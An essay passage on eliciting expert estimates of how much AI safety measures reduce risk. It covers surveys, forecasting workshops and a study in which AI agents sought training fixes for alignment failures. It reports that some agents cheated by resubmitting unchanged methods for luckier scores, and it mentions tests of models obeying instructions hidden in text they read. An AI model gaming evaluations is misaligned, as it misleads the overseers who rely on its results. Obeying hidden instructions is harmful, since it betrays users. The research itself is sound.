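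Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures would work or how feasible they were. An expert who expected the measures to fail half the time could have allowed for that in the second answer, but nobody can tell who did. The survey therefore gives an effect conditional on adoption, with no probability of adoption. It is direct elicitation with respect to whether the measures work, because it did not ask for that probability separately.

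The experts may also have imagined different sets of policies, as the researchers acknowledge. They kept the description short to avoid anchoring people on figures such as a share of GDP. If one expert was thinking of binding international limits and another of voluntary testing, the average of their answers does not estimate the effect of either.

The size of the reduction also depends on how high the first estimate was. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts study AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. If the experts overstated both probabilities for dangerous capabilities tenfold, the reduction would be about 1 point instead of 9.5, but the proportional reduction would still be about 44%. A panel that disagrees about the level of risk might therefore do better to estimate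 proportional effects, which an analyst can apply to any starting level.

A more detailed model of the risk can show which part of it a measure would affect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a risk such as cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer simulation then combines their estimates, first for a scenario without AI and then for one with AI of a given ability.

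Murray and colleagues use this model to estimate how much AI adds to a risk, but it could also estimate how much a safeguard removes. Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Halving the success rate would save $50 million a year, so a safeguard with a 40% chance of doing that would have an expected saving of $20 million. Experts would supply p, and the model would supply most of m1, much as economists did in the energy studies. The model would overstate the saving if attackers could switch to a method the safeguard did not block.

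### Two policies and a 30-point gap

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a workshop where they asked participants about both the adoption and the effect of interventions. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and an average of five or six answered each question (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*). The published figures are medians.

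One group of questions concerned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at making further improvements. Participants considered a limited version, where a language model improves the surrounding software that lets it carry out tasks. They also considered two US policies. One would restrict how models could use their own API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model), and the other would make it illegal to publish language models above a certain level of power.

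Participants gave a 5% chance that both policies would be in place by 2027. They put the chance of self-improvement at 60% with both policies and 90% with one or neither. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the difference gives

5% × (90% − 60%) = 1.5 percentage points

The 30-point gap sounds impressive, but most of it disappears once the low chance of adoption is included.

The 1.5 points come from the 5% chance that the policies are adopted without a campaign, so a campaign's effect depends only on how much it raises that chance. Raising it from 5% to 6% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 0.3 points, if the policies cause the whole gap.

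The harm people want to prevent is catastrophe, rather than self-improvement itself. The workshop's estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030, defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population. Suppose every such catastrophe required this kind of self-improvement, and preventing self-improvement removed the risk in proportion. Then lowering the chance of self-improvement by 1.5 points would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.03 points, or 3 in 10,000.

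### When a forecast gap is not an effect

Participants forecasted outcomes in worlds with and without the policies. Those worlds may also differ in other ways, which could explain some of the gap between the forecasts.

Workshop participants considered API restrictions separately and gave them a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. They put the chance of self-improvement at 67% with the restrictions and 90% without them. Some of this 23-point difference may be due to the publishing ban. If the chance of both policies being adopted is 5%, the ban is also in place in about five out of seven worlds with API restrictions.

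The forecasts can be separated. The 67% is an average over worlds with both policies, where the chance is 60%, and worlds with API restrictions alone:

67% = (5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × y

Solving this gives y of about 85%, so on these figures API restrictions alone would lower the chance of self-improvement by only about 5 points. The exact number is fragile because the inputs are rounded medians from a handful of people, but a campaigner who promised a 23-point reduction from API restrictions would clearly be overstating their effect by including that of the second policy.

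A conditional forecast can also make a useful policy look useless. Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. Worlds with the limits would therefore tend to be more dangerous, because a catastrophe is more likely to have already happened in them.

Suppose, to take invented figures for everything except the chances of limits, that half of all possible worlds have an early catastrophe, and that the limits would reduce the risk of a later disaster by a quarter in every world:

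| | Chance of limits | Later disaster without limits | Later disaster with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early catastrophe | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| No early catastrophe | 10% | 8% | 6% |

Three-quarters of the worlds with limits have had an early catastrophe, so their average risk of a later disaster is 12.75%. Fewer than half of the worlds without limits have had one, and their average risk is 13.25%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would report a gap of half a point. But imposing the limits in every world would lower the average risk by 3.5 points, from 14% to 10.5%, which is seven times the forecast gap.

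An interviewer can get closer to the causal effect by asking about the policy separately for worlds with and without an early catastrophe, then weighting the two differences by how common each kind of world is. Another approach is to ask experts to imagine that a law passed or failed by a single vote, so that the two worlds are alike in almost everything except the law. Drug trials achieve this similarity by assigning treatments at random. The two-stage question is simpler there partly because a doctor asked about patients who take a drug doesn't have to consider why they received it.

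Policies can also have opposing effects. Workshop participants expected limits on computing power to slow AI development, but they also expected slightly more developers to reach the front of the field, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more of it. They thought the benefits of slower progress would probably outweigh any additional racing. Asking only whether the policy would "work" would miss the second effect.

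### How far safety researchers agree

Most of the estimates so far concern large risks and broad policies, but organisations that fund AI safety research more often have to choose between modest proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) shows how hard that is. In the study, ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience graded 135 research proposals written by an AI model.

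Each proposal received a single overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose). Four researchers graded each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

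Across all judgements, the researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, little better than chance, and 49% afterwards. The headline figure of 68% agreement after discussion covers only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, roughly a fifth of the total. Agreement on these was 59% before discussion, but with so few judgements, some of the rise may be chance.

The researchers may know something about which proposals are better despite their low agreement. If one proposal in each pair really is better and the researchers make independent mistakes, 53% agreement implies that each of them picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. A majority of nine such researchers would be right about 78% of the time. But 53% is so close to the 50% expected by chance that the researchers may have had no shared judgement to pool.

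The overall score is a grade for quality, not an estimate of an effect, so the study does not test direct elicitation. It does show how a single number can hide differences in its components. The rubric suggested roughly averaging the scores for the research question and the approach, with more weight on whichever mattered more. With equal weights, a brilliant question with a hopeless approach (5 and 1) gets the same 3 as a decent question with a decent approach (3 and 3). Averaging the two scores risks the same mistake as averaging benefit and probability when ranking conservation projects.

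Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement. About 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% came from different views about a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty, or about how to combine them. Two-stage questions could help with both by showing whether people disagreed about the chance of success or the size of the benefit, and by using a formula to combine the two instead of leaving each person to do it their own way.

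However, 37% of the disagreements had simpler causes: a researcher had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question that prompted it. Splitting the score would not fix these problems. An evidence dossier like the ones drug companies prepare might help more, and so might asking people to grade only proposals in their own specialty, which Baig and colleagues recommend.

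### Forecasts that someone could score

Nobody will be able to check an estimate that a project reduced the risk of extinction by one basis point, because nobody would be alive to check it after an extinction, and if humanity survives, it would very probably have survived without the project. Smaller catastrophes are easier to observe, but the world will follow only one of the two scenarios in the Delphi survey, so the difference between them will remain a matter of judgement. Forecasts of cyber losses are easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, its makers can find out what went wrong.

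Testing is much faster with failures in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. For example, raising a score from 60% to 70% would close a quarter of the gap.

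The study has most of what a scored forecast requires. Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method and why it should work, and the system froze the paper so nobody could change the reasoning after seeing the result. But the instructions specified "no claimed outcome", so the 1,601 methods each have a dated explanation but no predicted success probability or effect size to compare with the results.

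The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The form they filled in asked for the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. For three of the seven failures they worked on, no human idea both improved the overall score and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. It would have been useful to know how many of the researchers expected this result.

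Adding forecasts would take a few minutes per method. Before training, the forecaster would estimate the probability that the method passes the ability check and improves the score, the share of the gap it would close if it does both, and its effect otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten methods a 60% chance of working, and expects those that work to close 40% of the gap and the rest to have no effect. The expected average effect is then 24%. If three methods work and close 40% of the gap on average, and the rest have no effect, the actual average is 12%. The error came entirely from overestimating the probability of success, which a single forecast of 24% could not have shown.

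The success condition would need to be defined as carefully as it was for antilock brakes. In one experiment, agents worked on a single test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two similar tests that the agents had not used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model 11.9% worse on the other. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted success on the first test while wrongly expecting a safer model.

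Base rates would vary just as much. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453 of them, and 405 passed the checks on general ability and excessive refusals. A forecaster could start from a success rate of 89% for trained methods or 34% for proposed ones. Yet on average, the winning methods improved results almost not at all on tests the agents hadn't worked on. When agents worked on three to five tests at once in the main experiments, the top method for each of the ten failures improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

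An organiser could use results like these to test two-stage elicitation directly, which is a test missing from the research on splitting judgements. With 400 independent methods, the success rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 points for the 30 drug trials considered earlier. The true margin would be wider because the agents often repeated themselves. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach.

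The organiser would have to score every method, or a random sample of them. Chen and colleagues note that their best result for each failure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. Comparing forecasts only with those best results would make optimistic forecasters look accurate. The rules would also have to limit each method to one attempt, because in 2.4% of cases the agents cheated, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

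Someone who forecasts these results well may still be unable to estimate the effect of a treaty or the risk of extinction, because the models were small, the training was short, and researchers already knew how to measure the failures. Bad forecasts would still be a reason to doubt the forecaster's larger claims. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. Those predictions would supply the success probability, but choosing between a likely small improvement and an unlikely large one would also require a forecast of the effect if the method works.
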